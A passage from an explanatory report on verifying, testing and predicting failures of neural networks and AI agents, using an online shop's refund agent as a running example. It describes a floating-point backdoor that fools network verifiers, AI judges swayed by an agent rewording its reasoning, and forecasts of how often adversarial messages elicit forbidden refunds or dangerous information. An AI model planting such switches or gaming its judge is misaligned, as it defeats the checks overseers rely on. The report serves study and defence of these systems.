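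An attacker could use this calculation as a hidden switch, so that the network works normally when the result is 1 and misclassifies its inputs when the result is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could correctly prove that the ideal network is safe, even though the deployed one is not. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of calculations in this way, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

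Verifying the ideal network more precisely would not help. The order of additions can also vary from run to run on parallel hardware, as Thinking Machines found with language models, so a proof about the deployed network has to cover every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues argue that such a proof is much harder to compute. They suggest that fixed-point arithmetic might help, since it can keep rounding errors within known limits. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead consider applying tools for verifying ordinary software to the code that runs the network.

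Rounding can affect verification results even without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, a tool whose developer acknowledges that its "proofs" are unsound, but the tolerance also led to new penalties for other tools.

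The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because even the organisers' reference calculation involves rounding.

### Networks inside control loops

When a network controls a vehicle, the network's output affects its next input. The verifier therefore starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and works out every command the network might give. It then uses equations of motion to calculate where those commands could lead, and repeats the process for each time step.

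*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks of this kind. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and the verifier has to show that the gap stays safe for five seconds. The controllers are small, often with 20 to 64 neurons per layer. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 instances, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for a cart balancing a pole, covers a range of starting conditions only 40% as wide in each dimension as the benchmark specifies.

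Small overestimates of the states a system could reach can build up from step to step. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the set of possible positions computed by the verification tool CORA grew too large to prove anything. Training a controller to be robust can make verification much faster. For a navigating robot, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but about two seconds for one trained this way.

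These proofs also depend on assumptions about people. One benchmark checks whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice will avoid another aircraft. The verification tool CORA tested four initial rates of descent. The aircraft stays clear in two of the four cases if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but in only one if the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration.

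### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems more broadly, an approach they called *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification within the world model. The car-following benchmark has a simple version of each. The equations of motion are the world model, the safe distance is the specification, and a tool such as CORA is the verifier.

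The main objection is that perception and everyday goals lack formal specifications. Nobody can write a formula that identifies every possible image of a stop sign, which is why developers train networks to recognise them. The competition's robustness properties require only that a network give nearly identical images the same label, so a network can be proved robust even when that label is wrong.

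Language raises a similar problem. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. Their designers made variants of each sentence with typing errors and different wording, and used an existing language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants. The verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box, but a new way of asking the question may fall outside it, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, studies a related "embedding gap" in programs that combine learned components with ordinary code.

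Bloomfield and Rushby regard broad guarantees of this kind as speculative. The objection is weaker for narrow harms, because a developer doesn't need to define good customer service to specify that an agent must never pay more than the price of an order. It is much stronger for a guarantee that the agent will treat customers considerately.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write very large proofs that a computer checks step by step, which reduces the work of verifying the ordinary software around a model. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that AI's early success rates at writing verified code were 27%, 44% and 82% in the programming languages Lean, Rust and Dafny, respectively. He expected these figures to improve soon and questioned whether people must deploy powerful neural networks directly. A network could instead write a conventional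 program, which is much easier to verify.

Verification tools are also becoming easier to use. *FM Meets AI* introduces add-ons that let coding agents choose a tool, run it and interpret the results, which previously required expertise in formal methods.

The online shop could ask a coding agent to write a payment program that refuses any refund more than 30 days after the recorded delivery date, along with a proof that the program always does so. The shop would benefit from this proof without having to verify its language model. If the refund agent consulted last year's policy and approved a late refund, the payment program would block it. Blocking the right refunds would still depend on the recorded delivery dates being correct.

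The shop must also make sure that the agent has proved the right statement. *New open tool* uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted, and presents a program, claimcheck, to help narrow it. A language model translates the proved statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the program compares the translation with that requirement. If the coding agent had counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, this comparison could expose the mistake. It would not reveal that the shop's policy does not cover goods that arrive broken, because the original requirement omits them too.

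## Controlled tests of AI agents

The shop can prove that its payment program blocks late refunds, but not that its agent reads messages correctly, finds the right order or gives customers accurate information. To check those things, the shop has to run the whole agent on complete tasks. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the task and the conditions, then repeats the task or changes one condition at a time.

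### What ordinary software tests assume

Ordinary testers expect a program to give the same result each time they repeat a test. The refund agent might read the policy before the order on one run and after it on the next, so its testers have to decide how much variation to accept. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, call this the *determinacy* mismatch between ordinary testing and agents, and describe four others:

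- *Decomposition*: testers build confidence in a system by testing its parts and a limited number of connections between them. The shop's order database and payment tool could both pass, and the agent could still copy the wrong order number from one to the other.
- *Specification*: testers need requirements they can check, but an instruction such as "escalate appropriately" depends on the situation.
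- *Environment*: testers use fixed data and simulated services, while the agent deals with real customers and with outside services that change.
- *Temporal*: testers try to settle whether a program is correct before release, but an agent's memory, tools and workflow keep changing afterwards.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that some of these problems are older than agents, since engineers have long tested programs whose results vary from run to run and machines that react to their surroundings. But they regard three difficulties as specific to agents, or much worse in them. First, nobody can list every acceptable sequence of actions. Second, agents and tools often communicate in ordinary language, which has no formal specification and can change meaning without notice. Third, an agent with a memory behaves differently depending on what has happened to it before. Ordinary tests remain useful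 for parts that behave like ordinary software, such as the shop's payment tool.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and identifies eight assumptions behind these practices. The five mismatches largely do not cover four of these assumptions.

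One assumption of a controlled test is that the tester controls the inputs, but an AI agent chooses some of its own inputs when it decides what to look up. Suppose a tester compares long customer messages with short ones, and the agent consults more documents when a message is long. If the agent makes more mistakes on long messages, the tester can't tell whether the length or the extra documents caused them.

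The calculations for failure-free test runs also assume that repeated trials are independent. If the refund agent keeps notes between cases, one mistaken note could lead to errors in the next hundred decisions. The calculations would then overstate the strength of the evidence.

Testers also assume that the system's objective stays fixed and that a person can step in when something goes wrong. An agent might gradually come to favor closing cases quickly over applying the policy, and a clerk who approves hundreds of its recommendations a day may stop reading them. Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and did no experiments to measure them.

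Researchers have studied how agents behave much more than whether evidence stays valid over time. Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers by main subject and found 105 on agent behavior and only 14 on lasting validity. The share of papers on lasting validity has fallen, from 7 of the 53 published before 2025 to 7 of the 209 published since. These counts don't measure the quality of the work, and they depend on one person's selection of papers. A second reviewer who sorted the same 262 papers put only 10 in the lasting validity group.

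### Testing without an answer key

A shop can easily collect thousands of customer messages, but paying clerks to work out the right response to each is expensive. Testers may still know how the response should change when the message changes. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, relies on this knowledge. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers. Changing a number's sign should not change its square, so a tester can check the program on a million numbers without knowing any of their squares.

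The tester starts with a *metamorphic relation*, which states that if two inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. A program then changes an existing input, runs the system on both versions and reports a failure if the outputs break the relation. For the refund agent, changing the customer's name should not change the decision. Moving the delivery date further into the past should never turn a refusal into an approval. If the agent breaks either relation, at least one of its two decisions is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

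Testers have written metamorphic relations for many kinds of language task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "good" to "excellent" in a review should not make the label less favourable. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the idea to document-processing systems, where saving a document in a different file format should not change the result.

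The largest experiment of this kind on language models is by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers, turned 36 of them into automatic tests and ran about 560,000 tests on three older models. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that one statement didn't establish whether a second was true, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second followed from the first.

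On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of the tests, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine faults. In some of the others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two answers differed in wording but were both acceptable. The researchers used another language model to judge whether two answers were similar enough, and its mistakes also affected the results.

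The tests also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for the original inputs, which let them compare the two methods:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the metamorphic test flagged only about a quarter of those errors. A model that makes the same mistake on both inputs often satisfies the relation. If the refund agent applies last year's 60-day limit to every request, it will pass every paraphrase test. However, in 11% of the tests, the relation exposed a possible fault that checking the original answer alone would have missed, so the two methods work best together.

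Terragni recommends that developers start with five to ten relations specific to their own system and track the failure rate over time. Relations for agents are less developed. One candidate is that a system's final answer should stay the same when it calls its component agents in a different order, provided the order doesn't matter for the task.

### Checking the steps as well as the result

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking number. The caller was the real customer, so the agent would pass a test that compares only the final booking with the correct one. An impostor who guessed a booking number could get past the agent in the same way.

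Some rules about an agent's steps are precise enough for a program to check. *MANTRA* (2026) describes tests that check whether an agent called the required tools with the right details and in the right order. It reports results for six models on 285 tasks, run five times each, and none of the models complied at a very high rate. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out either a required call or a call that an ordering rule depended on. Weaker models also tended to change a record before looking anything up, as the refund agent would if it paid a customer before finding the order.

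Other rules require judgement to check. A program can confirm that the agent looked up an order, but not that it treated an upset customer considerately. Testers increasingly give such checks to an *AI judge*, a language model that reads the record of a run and applies written criteria. The judge then acts as a test oracle, so its mistakes distort the results.

The evidence on AI judges is mixed. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which a judge that gathered its own evidence came close to human reliability on software tasks. They also cite the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, on which no judge did well on every type of task. In other studies, rewording the criteria without changing their meaning altered the verdicts, and changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. The last weakness is especially serious because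 an agent could get a better verdict by explaining itself differently.

Richard and colleagues conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploring results and choosing cases to inspect more closely than to certifying a system. A shop could follow this advice by having a clerk grade a few hundred runs and comparing the clerk's grades with the judge's. The sample should include runs that the judge passed.

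### How much behaviour the tests cover

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because the same code runs whatever the input. A substitute is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

Tests with a high coverage score can still miss faults. The two-neuron network in the earlier example outputs the distance between its two inputs. Suppose this output must never exceed 0.9. Testing the network on the inputs 0.6 and 0.5, and then on 0.5 and 0.6, activates both neurons and gives 100% coverage. The output is 0.1 each time, so both tests pass. But the inputs 1 and 0 produce an output of 1, which exceeds the limit.

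Richard and colleagues describe neuron coverage and several related measures as imperfect and hard to interpret. Most people who test agents also can't use these measures, because they don't have access to the models' inner workings. Rabanser and colleagues note that companies offering models such as GPT-4 and Claude over the internet don't give users this access.

Testers can instead measure how much of the agent's job their tests cover. Richard and colleagues report that researchers increasingly look for evidence that tests have exercised the intended workflow, the rules on using tools and the most important restrictions. The shop could list every tool the agent may use and every ground for refusing a refund, then make sure at least one test involves each.

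Combinations are harder to cover. If a request has five features, such as payment method and product type, and each can take four values, there are 1,024 possible combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every pair of values. It would find a fault that always appears when a customer pays by gift card for a sale item, but could miss one that appears only when the item is also damaged. Even testing every pair doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate, which also depends on the operational profile.

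### The difference between passing once and passing every time

Two agents with the same average score can behave differently. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If a tester runs every task five times, both agents succeed in about 90% of the runs. But A passes all five runs on only about 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), compared with 90% for B.

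| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Tasks passed in at least one run | 99.999% | 90% |

If each customer writes only once, both agents fail one customer in ten, so B isn't automatically better for the shop. But the shop can handle their failures differently. Tests can identify the tasks that B always gets wrong, and the shop can send those to a clerk. Nobody could make such a list for A, but if someone notices that A has failed, a second attempt usually works.

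Real agents fall between these extremes. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs on each of 200 customer-service tasks. GPT-5-mini sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on 111, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94. The researchers chose the 200 tasks from a set of 278 based on earlier runs with one of these models, so the shares might differ for the full set. A language model played the customer, so some of the variation may have come from the customer's side of the conversation.

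Five runs are often too few to reveal this variation. An agent that succeeds on a task 98% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five runs in a row, but a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs.

Random variation also makes it harder to compare two versions of a system. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. If a team tests a new prompt once and sees a slightly higher score, the difference may be due to chance.

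### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues studied how agents behave when testers repeat and disturb their tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. *GAIA* has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps to find a short answer. *Tau-bench* simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

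The study scores each model with twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well the agent performs after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of its instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
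| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

To measure consistency, the researchers ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where they could. The outcome score introduced earlier, (2p − 1)², is 0.36 when one run in five differs from the rest and 0.04 when the runs split three to two. With so few runs, luck raises the score. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2.

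For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy on these versions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. The score compares only averages, so an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

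*Fault injection* means causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes. The researchers' software disrupted each tool call with probability 0.2, most often by simulating a timeout, a server error or a limit on the number of requests. The test was milder than that rate suggests because, according to the published pseudocode, the software itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls return a lasting fault to the agent. In a ten-call task, the agent would have roughly a one in five chance of encountering one.

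The researchers also changed the format of data without changing its content, such as by replacing "14:00:00" with "2:00 PM" or renaming the fields in a database's replies. To measure predictability, they asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task. To assess safety, they used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. It rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier for agents in tau-bench's simulated airline than on the open web. They leave safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare but disastrous action.

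Safety and the match between models' stated confidence and their actual success rate improved most clearly. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. On tau-bench, the most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The match between confidence and success improved especially in Claude models. Even so, on tau-bench, most models' confidence gave little or no indication of which tasks they had completed correctly.

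Consistency barely improved, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Most models scored close to the maximum after tool faults and format changes. Lasting faults rarely reached the agent, so these scores don't show that an agent could cope with a tool that really failed one time in five. Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models handled it well on tau-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. A misunderstanding does less harm when an agent has only a few possible actions than when it can start an entirely different web search.

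Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The difference between agents A and B would shrink as models improve. If both succeeded 99% of the time, A would pass all five runs on 95% of the tasks and B on 99%. Even that gap would matter to a shop that tolerates one failure per 1,000 requests.

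The researchers acknowledge several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and each model ran with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, so a different setup could change the results. The safety scores depend on an AI judge. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the format changes cover only some of those that agents encounter in practice. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

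The results also include no models released after May 2026, and later ones may do better. *Divergent Paths*, which appeared in October 2026, adds evidence that results vary between runs. But its three models are all older than the newest ones in this study, so it doesn't show whether the latest models have become more consistent.

### When the test itself is wrong

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 for their main results, but also ran the full set to measure the effect of the errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised measured accuracy considerably. Among the reliability measures, predictability improved most, especially the match between confidence and success. Safety scores rose for almost all the agents, but consistency and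 robustness did not reliably improve.

A simplified example helps explain this pattern. Suppose an agent completes all 50 tasks correctly and is 95% confident each time, but the answer key wrongly rejects its work on the 24 faulty tasks. Its measured success rate is 52%, so it looks badly overconfident. On the 26 sound tasks, its success rate is 100%, so it is slightly underconfident. Without any change in the agent, excluding the faulty tasks shrinks the gap between its confidence and its measured success from 43 percentage points to 5.

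The same errors wouldn't change the agent's consistency score, because five wrongful rejections in a row count as perfectly consistent. They wouldn't change robustness either, because a task whose answers the key always rejects adds no successes to the accuracy before or after a disturbance, leaving the ratio between the two the same. Real errors are less uniform, since an ambiguous task may let an agent pass some runs and fail others.

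A wrong answer key can also hide a fault. If the shop bases its tests on last year's policy, an agent that approves a refund on day 45, which the current policy forbids, will pass. Once a developer corrects the agent, it will fail the same test, and the shop may conclude that the repair made it worse. Checking only the failures would miss the problem, because the faulty agent passed, so someone also has to compare a sample of the passes with the current policy.

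Removing faulty tasks makes a benchmark more accurate but smaller. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free tests, a perfect result on 26 tasks supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 11%, even if the tasks are a fair sample of real requests. Repeating each task five times adds no new situations. The benchmark can help the shop compare models, but it is far too small to show that an agent stays within one failure per 1,000 requests.

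## Predicting where an AI system will fail

If tests show that a shop's AI agent always gets certain tasks wrong, the shop can send those tasks to a clerk. Predicting failures on untested requests is harder, and researchers disagree about how far this is possible with systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

### The sceptical case

In the 2023 Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, Bailey argued that trust depends on anticipating what others will do. People can usually anticipate one another because they share the experience of being human, but they have no such insight into a neural network with trillions of parameters. In Bailey's example, a self-driving car must either hit a child or swerve and risk injuring its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice, but nobody could find the reason for the car's choice by examining its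 parameters.

Bailey thinks trust also has a moral side, because people expect others to act as they should, and doubts that AI systems respond to ethical norms as people do. Having a person approve each decision helps for now, but Bailey expects this to become impractical once AI systems work together too quickly for anyone to intervene.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its goals. He reasoned that anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than people.

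Bailey's argument applies to individual actions. A chess player who can't predict a single move by a strong chess program can still predict that it will win. The argument also makes the questionable assumption that people can't predict a system they don't understand. An insurer can estimate which drivers are likely to crash without knowing what any of them is thinking.

### Predicting success instead of behaviour

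*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that to trust an AI system, people need to predict only whether its results will be good enough. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants something original, so it doesn't need to know the words in advance. It does want to know whether the speech will offend anyone or persuade customers.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary systems for driving a car, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of trips. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, system B's on how foggy the weather is, and C's and D's on both. E and F succeed and fail in patterns that neither factor explains in any simple way. A's owner could avoid most failures by staying off winding roads, but F's owner wouldn't know which trips to cancel.

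To compare such systems, the paper defines a measure of *unpredictability*. For a single system and user, it looks like this:

Q = min E[(p̂(i) − V)²]

Here i is a task, such as a trip, and V is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The predictor p̂ estimates the probability of success before the trip. E is the average over trips, and "min" selects the best predictor from a permitted set, such as simple formulas that use one fact about the road. The squared error is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

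Someone who knows only the average would predict 62.5% for every trip. For any of the six systems, this gives a score of 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. A formula based on winding roads would bring A's score much closer to zero but would barely improve B's.

How predictable an AI system's failures are depends on the predictor as well as the system. Failures may look random until someone measures the right feature, so one failed attempt at prediction doesn't prove that a system is unpredictable. Chance can still limit how well anyone can predict them. If a system succeeds 70% of the time on identical tasks, even a perfect predictor can't achieve an expected Brier score below 0.21.

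A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a low Q is not enough. The paper recommends looking for a *validity envelope*, the largest set of conditions in which the system succeeds often enough and the predictions are accurate enough. The shop can use this to base its operating envelope on evidence. It could keep an agent that handles foreign orders badly if it can recognise those orders and send them elsewhere.

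*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2022 experiment in which older GPT-3 models converted untidy data into standard formats and were correct 55.2% of the time. A small separate model estimated the probability of success for each task, and the researchers rejected any task with an estimate below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, which raised the success rate on the remaining tasks to 69.2%. More than half of the failures remained, and a higher threshold would have rejected more correct answers.

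The GPT-3 models' own confidence predicted failure slightly better than the separate predictor did. For the largest model, its own confidence had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the separate predictor (lower is better). But the separate predictor could reject a task before anyone paid to run GPT-3 on it, and Rabanser and colleagues found on tau-bench that self-assessment is unreliable in many agents.

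### Why people's expectations mislead them

Sceptics' best evidence includes a 2024 study in *Nature* that compared smaller and larger models from several families, including GPT and LLaMA, on questions whose difficulty people had rated. Larger models and those with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but they still failed on some questions that people found easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. These models also declined fewer questions, and many of their additional answers were wrong.

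The study also found some evidence that errors can be predicted. A later version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that questions people rated as harder produced more errors. But the people who checked the answers made poor use of this information and often failed to spot errors.

The models in that study are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Several of the same researchers later asked whether a more detailed description of each task would predict success better than a single difficulty rating.

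### Matching abilities to demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks by what they require. It introduces 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as task length. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't require the ability at all, to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of these, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

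The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5% of a set of school-level mathematics problems that typically demand level 2, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. Both sets supposedly measure mathematical reasoning, so knowing only that the model was "good at mathematics" would not have been enough to predict either score.

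To predict success on individual questions, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model, using the demand ratings and an estimate of how easy each question was to guess. They measured each predictor's performance by pairing questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had got wrong. The *AUROC* is the share of these pairs in which the predictor gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Random predictions score 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

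The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The last column is a rough calculation of what each AUROC would mean for a user who wanted to reject 90% of the wrong answers, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Questions | AUROC | Calibration error | Right answers also rejected |
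|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 point | 45% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 52% |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 63% |

These predictors would be good at estimating how many of 1,000 questions a model will answer correctly. They are much less suited to finding nearly all the failures, because the user would also have to discard about half of the correct answers. A shop could still use one to decide which cases a clerk should check first.

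Describing the demands helped most on unfamiliar questions. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the demand-based predictor on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. It also took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the demand-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip.

Larger models were not harder to predict. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and the small models were among the least predictable. But on new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) attribute the larger drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That shortage matters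 more now, because newer models have long overtaken OpenAI's o1, the strongest in the study.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to apply the method to office and warehouse work. They compare it to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is a better guide to the next jump than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of past attempts. They estimated eight broad capabilities for six models from Google and OpenAI, using about 19,500 benchmark questions. They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their jobs and, for each activity, to divide 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most.

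Combining the two gives each model a suitability score for each of 18 activities, such as checking or communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in all 18. All the models did well on language and factual knowledge and worse on reasoning about objects and actions.

To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 artificial agents with known abilities and tried to recover those abilities from the agents' answers. The estimated profiles correlated with the true ones at 0.92 in shape and 0.98 in overall level. Because the simulation and the estimate used the same assumptions about how abilities combine, this result shows that the method is internally consistent, but not that real models combine abilities this way.

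Employers also can't use the scores to estimate how often a model will succeed. Employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it a task required, and an AI system may need different capabilities than a person doing the same job. Prunty and colleagues tested models without the tools and memory that workplace agents often have, and they haven't yet compared the scores with results from real use. They recommend using the method to choose which tasks to try in a pilot, not to replace the pilot.

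### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ability profiles help with tasks on which a model fails fairly often. But a model that never fails in testing may still fail after release, when it will face far more requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such failures by measuring how close each test came to a failure.

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 messages that try to talk the agent into a forbidden refund, and none works on the first attempt. A language model's replies vary, so each message still has some small probability of working if the customer sends it again. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*. It can differ between messages even though they all failed on the first attempt, and the largest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the shop collects more messages.

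Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds, which is roughly that of the most effective message out of n. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. Testers estimate them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend the curve. The formula says that each tenfold increase in the number of messages multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. If the best message out of 100 works once in 10,000 attempts and the best out of 1,000 works once in 1,000, then −log Q (in base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, so the fraction is three quarters. The next values are 2.25 and about 1.69:

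| Number of messages | Success rate of the most effective one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

The shop should also consider the total risk, because small chances add up over many attempts. If 100,000 customers each send a message that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a forbidden refund, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it.

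Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances, and the researchers used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes and models in this test. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the highest values.

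A factor of ten is a wide margin for a shop that wants to distinguish one failure per 1,000 requests from one per 10,000, but an estimate with that margin is still far more informative than a series of passed tests. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes little computation but misses replies that express the same content in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time.

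The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their requests in response to the model, and that customers may find new uses for it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which a forecast can go wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The paper proposes changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and reward the model when the test set predicts the worst failures in the deployment set. They report much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety or performance.

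Estimating small probabilities can also take a lot of computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. As the model writes its replies, their method uses signals from inside the model to identify the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare failure, and regularly shifts computation towards them. This produced estimates more efficiently and reliably than ordinary sampling.

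### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, *conformal prediction* offers a guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s.

Suppose the refund agent has to sort each request by its reason: damaged goods, wrong item, wrong size or a change of mind. The agent gives each reason a probability. The shop wants sets that include the true reason at least 90% of the time, and proceeds as follows:

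1. A clerk finds the true reason for 999 past requests that the agent's developers didn't use in training.
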